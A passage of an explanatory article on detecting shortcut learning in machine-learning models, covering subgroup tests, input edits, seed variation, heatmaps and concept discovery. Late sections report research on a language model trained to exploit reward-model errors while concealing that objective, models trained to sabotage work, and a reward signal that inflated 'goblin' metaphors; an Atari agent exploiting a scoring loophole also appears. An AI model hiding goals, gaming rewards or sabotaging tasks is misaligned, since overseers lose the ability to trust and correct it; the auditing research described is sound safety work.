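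A fall within groups doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. Tumours of the same grade resemble one another, so they may be harder to tell apart even for a model that uses the right evidence. The Warwick study therefore also compared the models with predictions based on the pathologist's grade alone. On some tasks, the models scored just over 80%, while grade alone scored about 75%. This limits how much the models can have added to what pathologists already knew, though it doesn't establish that they used grade. The researchers still see uses for the models in research and in deciding which patients to test first, but not as replacements for molecular tests.

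*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. He then labelled the test cases for drains. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for collapsed lungs with drains and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on treated patients, although an untreated collapsed lung is far more dangerous.

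Researchers call unrecorded subgroups within a label, like this one, hidden stratification. Some subgroups are simply harder to classify. A network for hip fractures detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, although no misleading cue was involved. Difficulty does not appear to fully explain the results for chest drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models were more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was present, even in patients whose lungs had not collapsed.

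Comparisons between groups are also unfair if one group contains more of the difficult diagnoses. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) deals with this by sampling the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group.

The tester also needs to know which cases contain the cue, and those labels can be wrong. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses a test set with equal numbers of patients in all four combinations of drain and collapsed lung. One of its two collections had no drain labels, so the researchers trained a network to detect drains, which had an AUC of 0.84 on a balanced set of only 60 images, and kept its most confident predictions. Errors in group labels make the accuracy gap between groups look smaller. If a model is 95% accurate with drains and 70% accurate without, and 15% of the cases labelled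 as each group belong in the other, the measured accuracies will be about 91% and 74%. Keeping only confident predictions should reduce these errors, but it probably also removes the drains that are hardest to see.

Even with perfect group labels, a model that passes a group test has been checked only on the groups that somebody thought to define. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that performance can depend on properties of the image signal that clinical records don't include.

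### Groups with few cases

The groups that matter most are often the smallest. Suppose a test set contains 20 diseased patients without markers and a model detects 18 of them, or 90%. The model's true detection rate could be much higher or lower. For an observed proportion p among n cases, a standard 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

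| Cases in the group | Detected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% |
| 2,000 | 90% | 89% to 91% |

With only 20 cases, the model's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%. Even if the model detected all 20, the interval would extend down to 84%. At a detection rate of 90%, a hospital would need about 200 such patients to get a lower limit of at least 85%. These patients make up only 5% of the X-rays in the two-hospital example, so the hospital would have to collect about 4,000 X-rays or look for these patients specifically.

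Small groups can also cause false alarms. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of ten separate groups, and each group is tested on 20 cases, there is a 36% chance that at least one group will score 75% or lower. The worst group in a long list therefore needs a second test on new cases before anyone tries to repair the model. A large enough gap can still show up in a small group. The hip-fracture test had only 38 subtle fractures, so the interval around the 90% rate for these runs from roughly 77% to 96%, but the overall rate of 98.1% lies outside it.

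### New sites

The pneumonia study described earlier, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from three institutions and helped to establish the practice of testing models at other hospitals. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence, including a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, that traces of how hospitals produce their images can correlate with diagnoses.

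The tester runs the unchanged model on labelled cases from a place, period or machine that contributed no training data. They should report both AUC and accuracy at the cut-off the hospital will use, because the two measures can reveal different faults. At the second hospital in the example, the marker model and the classifier that combined both cues have the same accuracy, but their AUCs are 0.5 and 0.85 respectively, so a lower cut-off would help only the combined classifier.

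A model can fail this kind of test even when the new patients come from the institution that supplied its training data. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays on two sets of patients from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which continued until January 2022. The disease, its treatment and the mix of patients may all have changed as the pandemic went on. The original result may also have depended on how the researchers divided the first set into training and test cases, and in one follow-up experiment they redrew the training set 200 times.

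A drop in performance at a new site therefore does not show what caused it. Achara and colleagues note that testing on new data can expose gaps between subgroups but does not show which part of the image is responsible. The pneumonia researchers could identify the hospital cue as the cause only because they had also varied its strength in the training data.

A pass at a new site is just as ambiguous if that site shares the cue. A third hospital might also put markers on its sickest patients' X-rays, and the marker model would score 90% there too. The most informative site is one where the suspect cue has a different relationship to the disease, so the tester should measure that relationship before choosing a site. Several hospitals with the same equipment and routines may provide less evidence than one whose equipment and routines differ.

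### Altered inputs

A more direct test is to change only the suspect cue in an input and compare the model's answers before and after. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation. A tester could erase the marker from the 500 X-rays that have one and add it to the 500 that don't. The marker model would change its answer on all 1,000, and the lung model would change none. The tester doesn't need to know the diagnoses, because the edit doesn't change the patients' lungs.

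Counting changed answers can miss weaker reliance on a marker. Suppose a model adds or subtracts 1.73 depending on the lungs, as in the earlier log-odds calculation, but only 1.10 depending on the marker. The lungs always determine the diagnosis, so erasing the marker never changes it. But for a patient with diseased-looking lungs, erasing the marker lowers the predicted chance of disease from 94% to 65%. If the hospital treated patients with the highest scores first, the marker would affect who was treated first. Testers should therefore also record the change in probability.

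Text is harder to edit than a corner of an X-ray, because removing a word can change the meaning. *UNMASK* uses one language model to rewrite sentences so that a suspect pattern disappears, a short program to confirm that it has gone, and another language model to check that the correct label still applies. For each accepted pair it then calculates

shift = P(suspect label | edited text) − P(suspect label | original text)

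Under this method, a classifier counts as using a cue only if the average shift is negative, large enough to matter and statistically significant. The researchers tested classifiers trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Of ten cues that predicted labels in the data, a classifier built on the language model BERT used nine, while one built on the similar model RoBERTa used six. The RoBERTa classifier ignored cues for contradiction that the BERT classifier used. Auditing the training data could not have revealed this difference, because both classifiers were trained on the same data.

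Edits can also mislead, because the model may react to the edit itself. If a tester covers the marker with a black square, the network's answer may change because it has probably never seen an X-ray with a black square in that corner. If the tester blurs the marker, the network may still detect the smudge, and an unchanged answer will wrongly suggest that it doesn't rely on the marker. Testers can make the same edit somewhere harmless, such as an empty corner, and subtract any effect it has. They can also remove the cue in several ways and check whether the results agree.

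An edit may also remove real evidence along with the suspect cue. D'Amour and colleagues altered hospital records to test whether a model that predicts kidney injury relied on the time of day when staff ordered blood tests. That time mostly reflects hospital routine, but they acknowledge that kidney function also varies over the day, so changing the time only approximated a change in routine.

### Comparing natural photographs

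Testers can avoid artificial edits by finding real images with and without the cue. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates this for models that answer questions about images. GPT-4 first lists things that often appear near an object, such as a road near a fire hydrant. After filtering the list, the method uses an object detector to rank photographs by how clearly each cue appears. It then takes the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking and asks the model, in three wordings, whether the hydrant is present.

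If every photograph contains a hydrant, the difference between the two ends measures how much the cue helps the model recognise one. If none of them do, the difference measures how often the cue makes the model report a hydrant that isn't there. The table gives average results on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, using the cue with the largest effect for each object.

| Model | Object present: recognised with cue | Object present: recognised without cue | Object absent: reported with cue | Object absent: reported without cue |
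|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Every model did worse when the cue was missing, and reported absent objects several times as often when the cue was present. Picking the largest of many measured effects somewhat overstates its size, since it ranks first partly because of chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and concluded that the effects were real. They also warn against using the figures to rank the models. The four open models have only 7 to 11 billion parameters, so much larger systems may behave differently.

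Natural photographs differ in more than one way, which is their main weakness. A hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller, older or half hidden, and any of these could make it harder to recognise. For this reason, *UNMASK* argues that SpurLens measures a correlation and not what the cue itself contributes.

Hosseini and colleagues also tested models on edited photographs. Image models divide a photograph into patches and convert each into a set of numbers called a token. The researchers deleted the tokens that covered the object, then asked the model whether the object was there. On COCO, Qwen2-VL answered yes for 35.3% of the edited photographs with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. For natural photographs that had never contained the object, the figures were 13.5% and 1.8%. The researchers think the rates rose because the edited images were unlike anything in training, but the shape of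 the gap may also have revealed the object. Either way, results from these edited images greatly overstate how often the model reports absent objects, although the rates were higher with the cue in both kinds of image.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

Two copies of a model trained on the same data with the same code may not pass or fail the same tests, because training involves random choices, such as the starting values of some parameters and the order of the examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices. D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in such details, confirmed that their held-out accuracy was nearly equal, and stress-tested them.

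A training process is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The marker at the first hospital caused a different problem. The most accurate classifier there had to follow the marker, so retraining would tend to produce the same fault. When training is underspecified, a sound model and a faulty one get the same score, and chance determines which one the engineers get.

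Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. Early data are enough to estimate this rate, but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. In the standard model of an epidemic, about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, so accuracy on that data can't show which forecast is right.

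The same thing happens in large neural networks. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model called BiT. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs, distorted versions of those photographs, and ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

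| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely helped predict how well it would handle the distortions.

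In medical models the differences were subtler but more worrying. The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease on images from four types of camera, then tested them on images from a fifth. AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from the new camera did not easily explain the difference. Two copies had about equally reliable predicted probabilities on the four familiar cameras but not on the fifth. Ten copies of a skin-condition model also varied more within some skin types than overall, but there was only weak evidence, from one skin type, that this was more than chance.

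The random seed can also affect how much a model relies on a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times, producing 100 models that rate how similar two sentences are. Each model compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between a model's preference for one sex and the share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. All the models were similarly good at the main task, so high accuracy did not require a strong gender association.

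### Approving a single trained model

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model, and that anyone comparing architectures or training methods needs to test several seeds. A hospital should therefore test the exact parameters it will use. If the supplier retrains the model, the old results don't carry over, even if the code, data and held-out accuracy are the same.

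Engineers can also use this variation by training ten copies and keeping the one that does best on the stress tests, probably with little loss of ordinary accuracy. But the winning score will be too high. If ten models each had a true detection rate of 90% and made independent errors, there would be a 73% chance that at least one would detect all 20 patients in a group. Real copies share many of their errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The engineers should therefore choose the model on one set of cases and measure it on another.

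The hospital also needs a separate test for each behaviour it depends on. When D'Amour and colleagues ran a dozen stress tests on 100 language classifiers, a good score on one test was usually a poor predictor of good scores on the others, except on tests of the same weakness. The model should be approved only for the conditions tested. A clinic that buys a different camera needs to test the model on its own labelled images first, and 20 images are too few.

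## Searching for misleading cues nobody has named

Every test in the previous section requires a cue that somebody already suspects. For example, a tester can compare X-rays with and without markers only after somebody has thought of markers. When nobody has a cue in mind, the tester can look for candidates in a map of what the model relied on, a list of concepts it has learned, a group of similar mistakes, or suggestions from a language model. These methods also turn up harmless cues, so each candidate then has to go through the earlier tests.

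### Mapping what a model relied on

An attribution is an estimate of how much one part of an input contributed to the model's output. For an image, an attribution method gives every pixel a score, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap.

Attributions are easy to calculate for a model that adds up its evidence. In the earlier log-odds calculation, the attributions for an X-ray with a marker but healthy-looking lungs were +2.20 for the marker and −1.73 for the lungs. In a neural network, each pixel's effect depends on the other pixels, so there are no separate contributions to read off.

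One substitute is the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the model's score S would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient can miss important evidence. If a marker already brings S close to its maximum, making the marker slightly brighter barely changes S, even though erasing it would change the answer.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output itself. It starts with the final score and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time. An input i receives relevance from each neuron j that it feeds:

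R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) × R_j

Here z_ij is the amount that i contributed to j. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron whose relevance is 2, they receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the model's output.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP to compare two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model. Both recognised horses very accurately. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but on some images the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had one.

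The researchers then cut the tag out of the images, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's prediction of "horse" but barely affected the network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse". The fault had occurred naturally in a data set that many researchers used.

Heatmaps also exposed a loophole in a video game. A network that had learned to play Atari pinball got excellent scores, but its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. When the researchers watched the games, they found that the network kept the ball rolling over a high-scoring switch by nudging the table, which would have stopped the game on a real pinball machine.

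### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Nobody can study the heatmap of every image in a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person needs to look at only a few from each group:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
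3. Link similar heatmaps, then look for clusters with many links inside them and few links between them.
4. Use the eigenvalues of a matrix built from those links to judge how many clusters there are. Four completely separate clusters would give four eigenvalues of zero followed by a jump, and a large jump in real data suggests well-separated clusters.
5. Show the clusters to a person, who decides whether each one reflects a sensible strategy.

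SpRAy found four clusters for the Fisher vector model's horse images. The model relied on the horse and rider in one cluster, and on hurdles and other riding equipment in another. The remaining two contained copyright tags, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images.

The researchers already knew about the tags, so SpRAy's discovery about aeroplanes is better evidence that it can find unknown faults. The neural network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. The padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. People had inspected heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing this. After seeing SpRAy's results, the researchers changed the method of padding and found that this strongly affected the network's output.

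Clustering works less well when a cue has no fixed place. A tag that is always in a corner produces similar heatmaps, but a cue that moves around or covers the whole image may not. Achara and colleagues note that cues linked to demographic groups can be too diffuse to locate in a consistent region. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy on small data sets in which very few images contradicted the cue, and found that it struggled with this imbalance and also with complex features.

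### Finding concepts inside a network

A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but a person still has to work out what it is. Concept discovery instead looks for patterns in the network's internal activity. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) developed a version that needs ordinary labels but no list of suspected cues.

One method takes all the images that a model assigns to one class, cuts them into patches and records the activity that each patch produces in a late layer. This gives a table A of non-negative numbers, with a row for each patch. The method then approximates A as U × Wᵀ, where U and W are also non-negative. Each column of W is a concept, meaning a pattern of activity that occurs in many patches, and U records how strongly each patch expresses it. A person can interpret a concept by looking at the patches that express it most.

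To find suspicious concepts, Vitry and colleagues use the model's mistakes. For each one, they calculate how the internal activity would have to change to make the correct answer more likely, and move it one step in that direction without changing the model's parameters. They reason that a landbird which the model missed still looks like a landbird, so the step will mostly add the background that the model expected. If the model mistook a waterbird for a landbird, the step should remove that background. A concept's score is

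score = ½ × [(share of missed cases where it is active after the step − share before) + (share of false alarms where it is active before the step − share after)]

Suppose a forest concept is active in 10% of the missed landbirds before the step and 80% after it. Among the waterbirds labelled as landbirds, it is active in 90% before and 30% after. Its score is ½ × (0.7 + 0.6) = 0.65, above the researchers' threshold of 0.55.

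One test of the method used Waterbirds, a data set made by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds. In the training images, the background matches the type of bird 95% of the time. Concepts above the threshold mostly represented backgrounds. An image-labelling program described one as bamboo and others with words such as "wave" and "sea".

The second test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The model had to recognise blond hair, and the researchers selected training images so that hair colour and gender were strongly correlated. The flagged concepts matched gender only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.12 for other concepts. On Waterbirds, the corresponding correlations with background were 0.39 and 0.15. Judging by its patches, one concept appeared to be the shape and length of the hair. Hair length is a partial sign of gender, but a tester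 who saw only those patches might not make the connection.

Switching off the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.9% to 63.8%, whereas switching off the same number of randomly chosen concepts gave 43.7%. This is good evidence that the model used the flagged concepts. On CelebA, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but the random results varied too much between runs for a firm comparison.

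The method could raise false alarms in medicine because it assumes that missed cases contain clear evidence of the right answer. The hip-fracture network described earlier did worse on subtle fractures. If a fracture is barely visible, the correcting step may strengthen a legitimate fracture concept, which would then get a high score. The method also needs enough mistakes to analyse.

A sparse autoencoder can extract many more concepts. It is a small network that learns to rewrite another model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. If x is the activity at one layer, a simple version computes

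features: h = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

reconstruction: x̂ = W₂h + b₂

and training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ × (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …)

The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The second penalizes active features, so most are zero for any given input. There may be thousands of features, and people interpret each one by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. They can then check which features are active when the model behaves oddly. Their interpretation is still a guess, and the reconstruction x̂ may omit a cue that was present in x.

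### Describing sounds in words

Listening to thousands of sound clips is even slower than looking at heatmaps. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, had language models do much of this work. Their system divides each clip into tenths of a second, silences different parts to see which affect the classifier, and keeps the most important 10% of the recording. Six audio language models describe what remains. A text model then condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into a few concepts per class, and the system keeps those that at least three audio models support.

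The researchers planted five correlations by choosing which clips to use in training. For instance, in one classifier's training clips, applause occurred only alongside laughter. They tested each classifier on clips with and without the extra sound. Each recall figure is the average of the classifier's recall on the target sound and its recall on all other sounds.

| Target and planted cue | Recall with cue | Recall without cue | Related concept found |
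|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |

Recall fell significantly without the cue for four of the five shortcuts, so Bolaños and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had learned those four. The system named three of them clearly but described the wind only as a continuous sound, although a listener could still identify it from the clips.

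The researchers report no false alarms, meaning that the system never named a planted cue for a classifier that had not learned it. A tester who did not know which cues had been planted would have had a harder time. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the concepts included "Explosion" and "Beep", and more of the audio models supported "Beep" than "Applause". The researchers think the explosions were misheard applause and the beeps were pieces of music cut short. They present such surprises as a strength because the classifier might use the music, but they did not test whether it did.

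### Grouping similar mistakes

Another approach is to start with the model's errors and look for a kind of case, called a slice, on which it often fails. Domino, a method from 2022, represents examples as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar examples. Its embeddings cover both images and text, so once it finds a group with many errors, it can also describe that group in words.

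At the first hospital, grouping the marker model's errors could separate 50 diseased patients without markers from 50 healthy patients with them. But the technicians mostly used markers on a ward with sicker patients, so the missed patients would also tend to have milder disease. Someone looking at their X-rays might reasonably conclude that the model does poorly on mild cases and collect more of them, but the model would still rely on the marker.

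Achara and colleagues make the same point about slices in general. A model may do poorly on a group because of one misleading cue, several cues, or a lack of real evidence in the images, and identifying the group doesn't show which. In the example, the tester can find out by erasing and adding markers, but must first think of markers as a possible cue.

This approach also depends on the model making mistakes. If every diseased patient at the first hospital had a marker and no healthy patient did, the marker model would be right every time, leaving no errors to group. Its heatmaps could still highlight the marker.

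### Asking a language model for suspects

People tend to suggest cues that they have seen before. *UNMASK*, whose method for testing text cues appeared in the previous section, uses a language model to propose them. The language model reads small batches of training examples without their labels, suggests patterns in the wording, and writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Each program can then run on the whole data set.

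The system repairs faulty programs and removes duplicates, then tests whether each pattern is associated with a label in one part of the data, and again in another. It measures the strength of the association by the odds ratio, the odds of the label with the pattern divided by the odds without it. For the hospital marker, the odds of disease are 9 to 1 with the marker and 1 to 9 without it, so the odds ratio is 81.

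The system then checks examples that contain the pattern but for which the label associated with it is wrong. A classifier that relies on the pattern should mislabel these examples unusually often. Patterns that pass this check go on to the editing test described earlier.

One of the ten patterns the system found in MultiNLI, the sentence-pair data, combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It had an odds ratio of about 10 for contradiction, yet neither of the classifiers tested relied on it. The researchers also tried the system on film reviews, where words of praise naturally go with positive labels. Thirteen of the words and phrases it found had enough examples to test, and by the system's measure the classifiers relied on none of them. This is expected, because an edit that removes one word of praise but keeps the review positive has to leave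 other praise in place.

The MultiNLI results are weaker evidence that the system can find unknown cues. Researchers had written about negation and word overlap in this kind of data for years, so the language model's training data probably included their work. The same is true of a test on online comments, where the system found that mentions of certain identities were associated with the label "toxic". Without access to demographic labels, it recovered six of the eight identities that human annotators had marked, but missed "male" and "female". The faults in both tests did at least occur naturally in real data.

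A short program also cannot describe every cue. *UNMASK* acknowledges that its programs mostly cannot capture topic, style and meaning. In a search of six sets of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of the 95 patterns proposed for one set passed the statistical tests. That set might have no misleading cues, or it might have some that the programs could not express.

### Whether a heatmap depends on the model

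A heatmap can look convincing without containing any information about the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrated this with an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture. The edge detector uses no trained model, but its output closely resembled the heatmaps that some methods produce.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests of whether a heatmap explains what a model has learned. One replaces the model's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. The other trains a new model on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, which leaves it no better than chance on new images. The heatmap should change substantially in both cases.

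Heatmaps based on the plain gradient changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, as did those from GradCAM, which uses a late layer to produce a coarser map. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced almost the same heatmap however many layers they randomised. Someone using it to debug a model might therefore be looking at little more than an outline of the image.

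Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The method adds up gradients as the image changes gradually from blank to the original, then multiplies them by the difference between the two images. Randomisation scrambled the positive and negative scores, but the outline of a bird was still visible because the multiplication had put it there. A person looking at the heatmap could easily have missed the change. LRP may have a similar weakness, since one version is equivalent under certain conditions to multiplying the gradient by the input. But Lapuschkin and colleagues' evidence about horses does not depend on how the heatmaps look, because they also edited the tags.

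The results of these tests depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its heatmaps clearly differed from those of a random model. In a photograph of a single bird, the bird's outline and the evidence for the label are in the same place, so it is hard to tell which one a heatmap shows. A developer should therefore test a heatmap method on images that resemble those the model will see and contain several things the method could highlight.

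### Whether people find a fault without a hint

Even a heatmap that depends on the model may not help someone who does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting three cues in images: a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the class associated with that cue more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

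The table shows how similar the heatmaps were in the bone-age task with the hospital tag. Identical heatmaps would score 1, and the researchers treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of several noisy copies of an image.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
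| Sound model on tagged images, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The faulty model's heatmaps highlighted the tag, so they could help someone who already suspected it. But the sound model's heatmaps also highlighted the tag somewhat, even though that model did not use it. A tester who trusted the heatmaps might try to repair a sound model.

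The bottom row represents a tester who sees only images without the tag. The researchers take it as evidence that the heatmaps would not reveal the fault. The numbers clearly support this for guided backpropagation, where the two models' heatmaps were nearly the same. The heatmaps from the other methods differed considerably between the models, but this would rarely help in practice, since a tester has no sound copy of the model for comparison. The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag or stripes, even for someone who knew about it.

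In another part of the study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, said whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Others saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on concepts that somebody supplies. The table gives the median answers.

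| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warned about possible cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who were not warned, those who saw an explanation were less enthusiastic about the faulty model than those who saw none, but their median answer was still neutral. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may be effective even when the cue is unknown.

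SpRAy's success with the aeroplanes is compatible with the 2022 results. Lapuschkin and colleagues searched a large set of images that contained the padding, whereas a tester who examines a few images without the cue has little chance of finding it. A search should therefore include data from the same source as the training set, even though those data are poor for measuring accuracy. It should also compare many images and follow each discovery with an edit.

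### A blind audit of a language model

The AI company Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a hidden objective in a language model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from reward models by exploiting errors in them. These errors resemble the preference for long answers discussed earlier.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers first trained the model on artificial documents describing 52 of these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They also penalised it for revealing its objective. The model also exploited errors that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than 47 separate habits.

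Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that found the objective had access to the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing behaviour and using sparse autoencoders.

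This is encouraging evidence that auditors can find a fault nobody has described to them, but weaker evidence about which tool made the difference. The training data contained documents about the errors the model exploited, so a search could turn up something close to a written account of the fault. A natural fault, like the copyright tag on the horses, seldom comes with documents explaining it. Only one team was restricted to prompts, so its failure might partly reflect its members' skill or bad luck.

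The exercise is difficult to repeat. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that people cannot play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt, and that expert auditors vary in skill and are hard to recruit. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reproduced the model and released it so that other researchers can test auditing methods on it, but they did not repeat the contest between human teams.

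Anthropic has since set up another blind game with three versions of an internal model that it trained to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data. The company did not train these models to hide the sabotage, so they should be easier to catch than a model that does hide it. Planting the faults lets researchers count how many the auditors miss. Nobody can do this for natural faults, because nobody knows about the ones that every search has missed.

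## Tracing a fault to the data, reward or internal feature behind it

After someone notices a fault, developers need to find its source, which may be a batch of training examples, a reward, or an earlier model whose outputs became training data. OpenAI has published a detailed account of one such search, for a fairly harmless fault.

### The goblin investigation

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that no evaluation score or training measurement revealed the habit. The company began investigating the model's verbal tics in November 2025, after users complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include both words in the investigation. They found that ChatGPT's use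 of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

These counts confirmed that the habit was real but didn't show where it came from. When mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI broke them down by the personality users had chosen for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly across personalities.

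The standing instructions for Nerdy, which were to be playful and enjoy the world's strangeness, could explain part of this. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the data sets examined, whereas a reward unaffected by creatures should do so in about half. OpenAI doesn't give the number of data sets or the size of the difference, so it is hard to judge how strong the incentive was. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model produced them.

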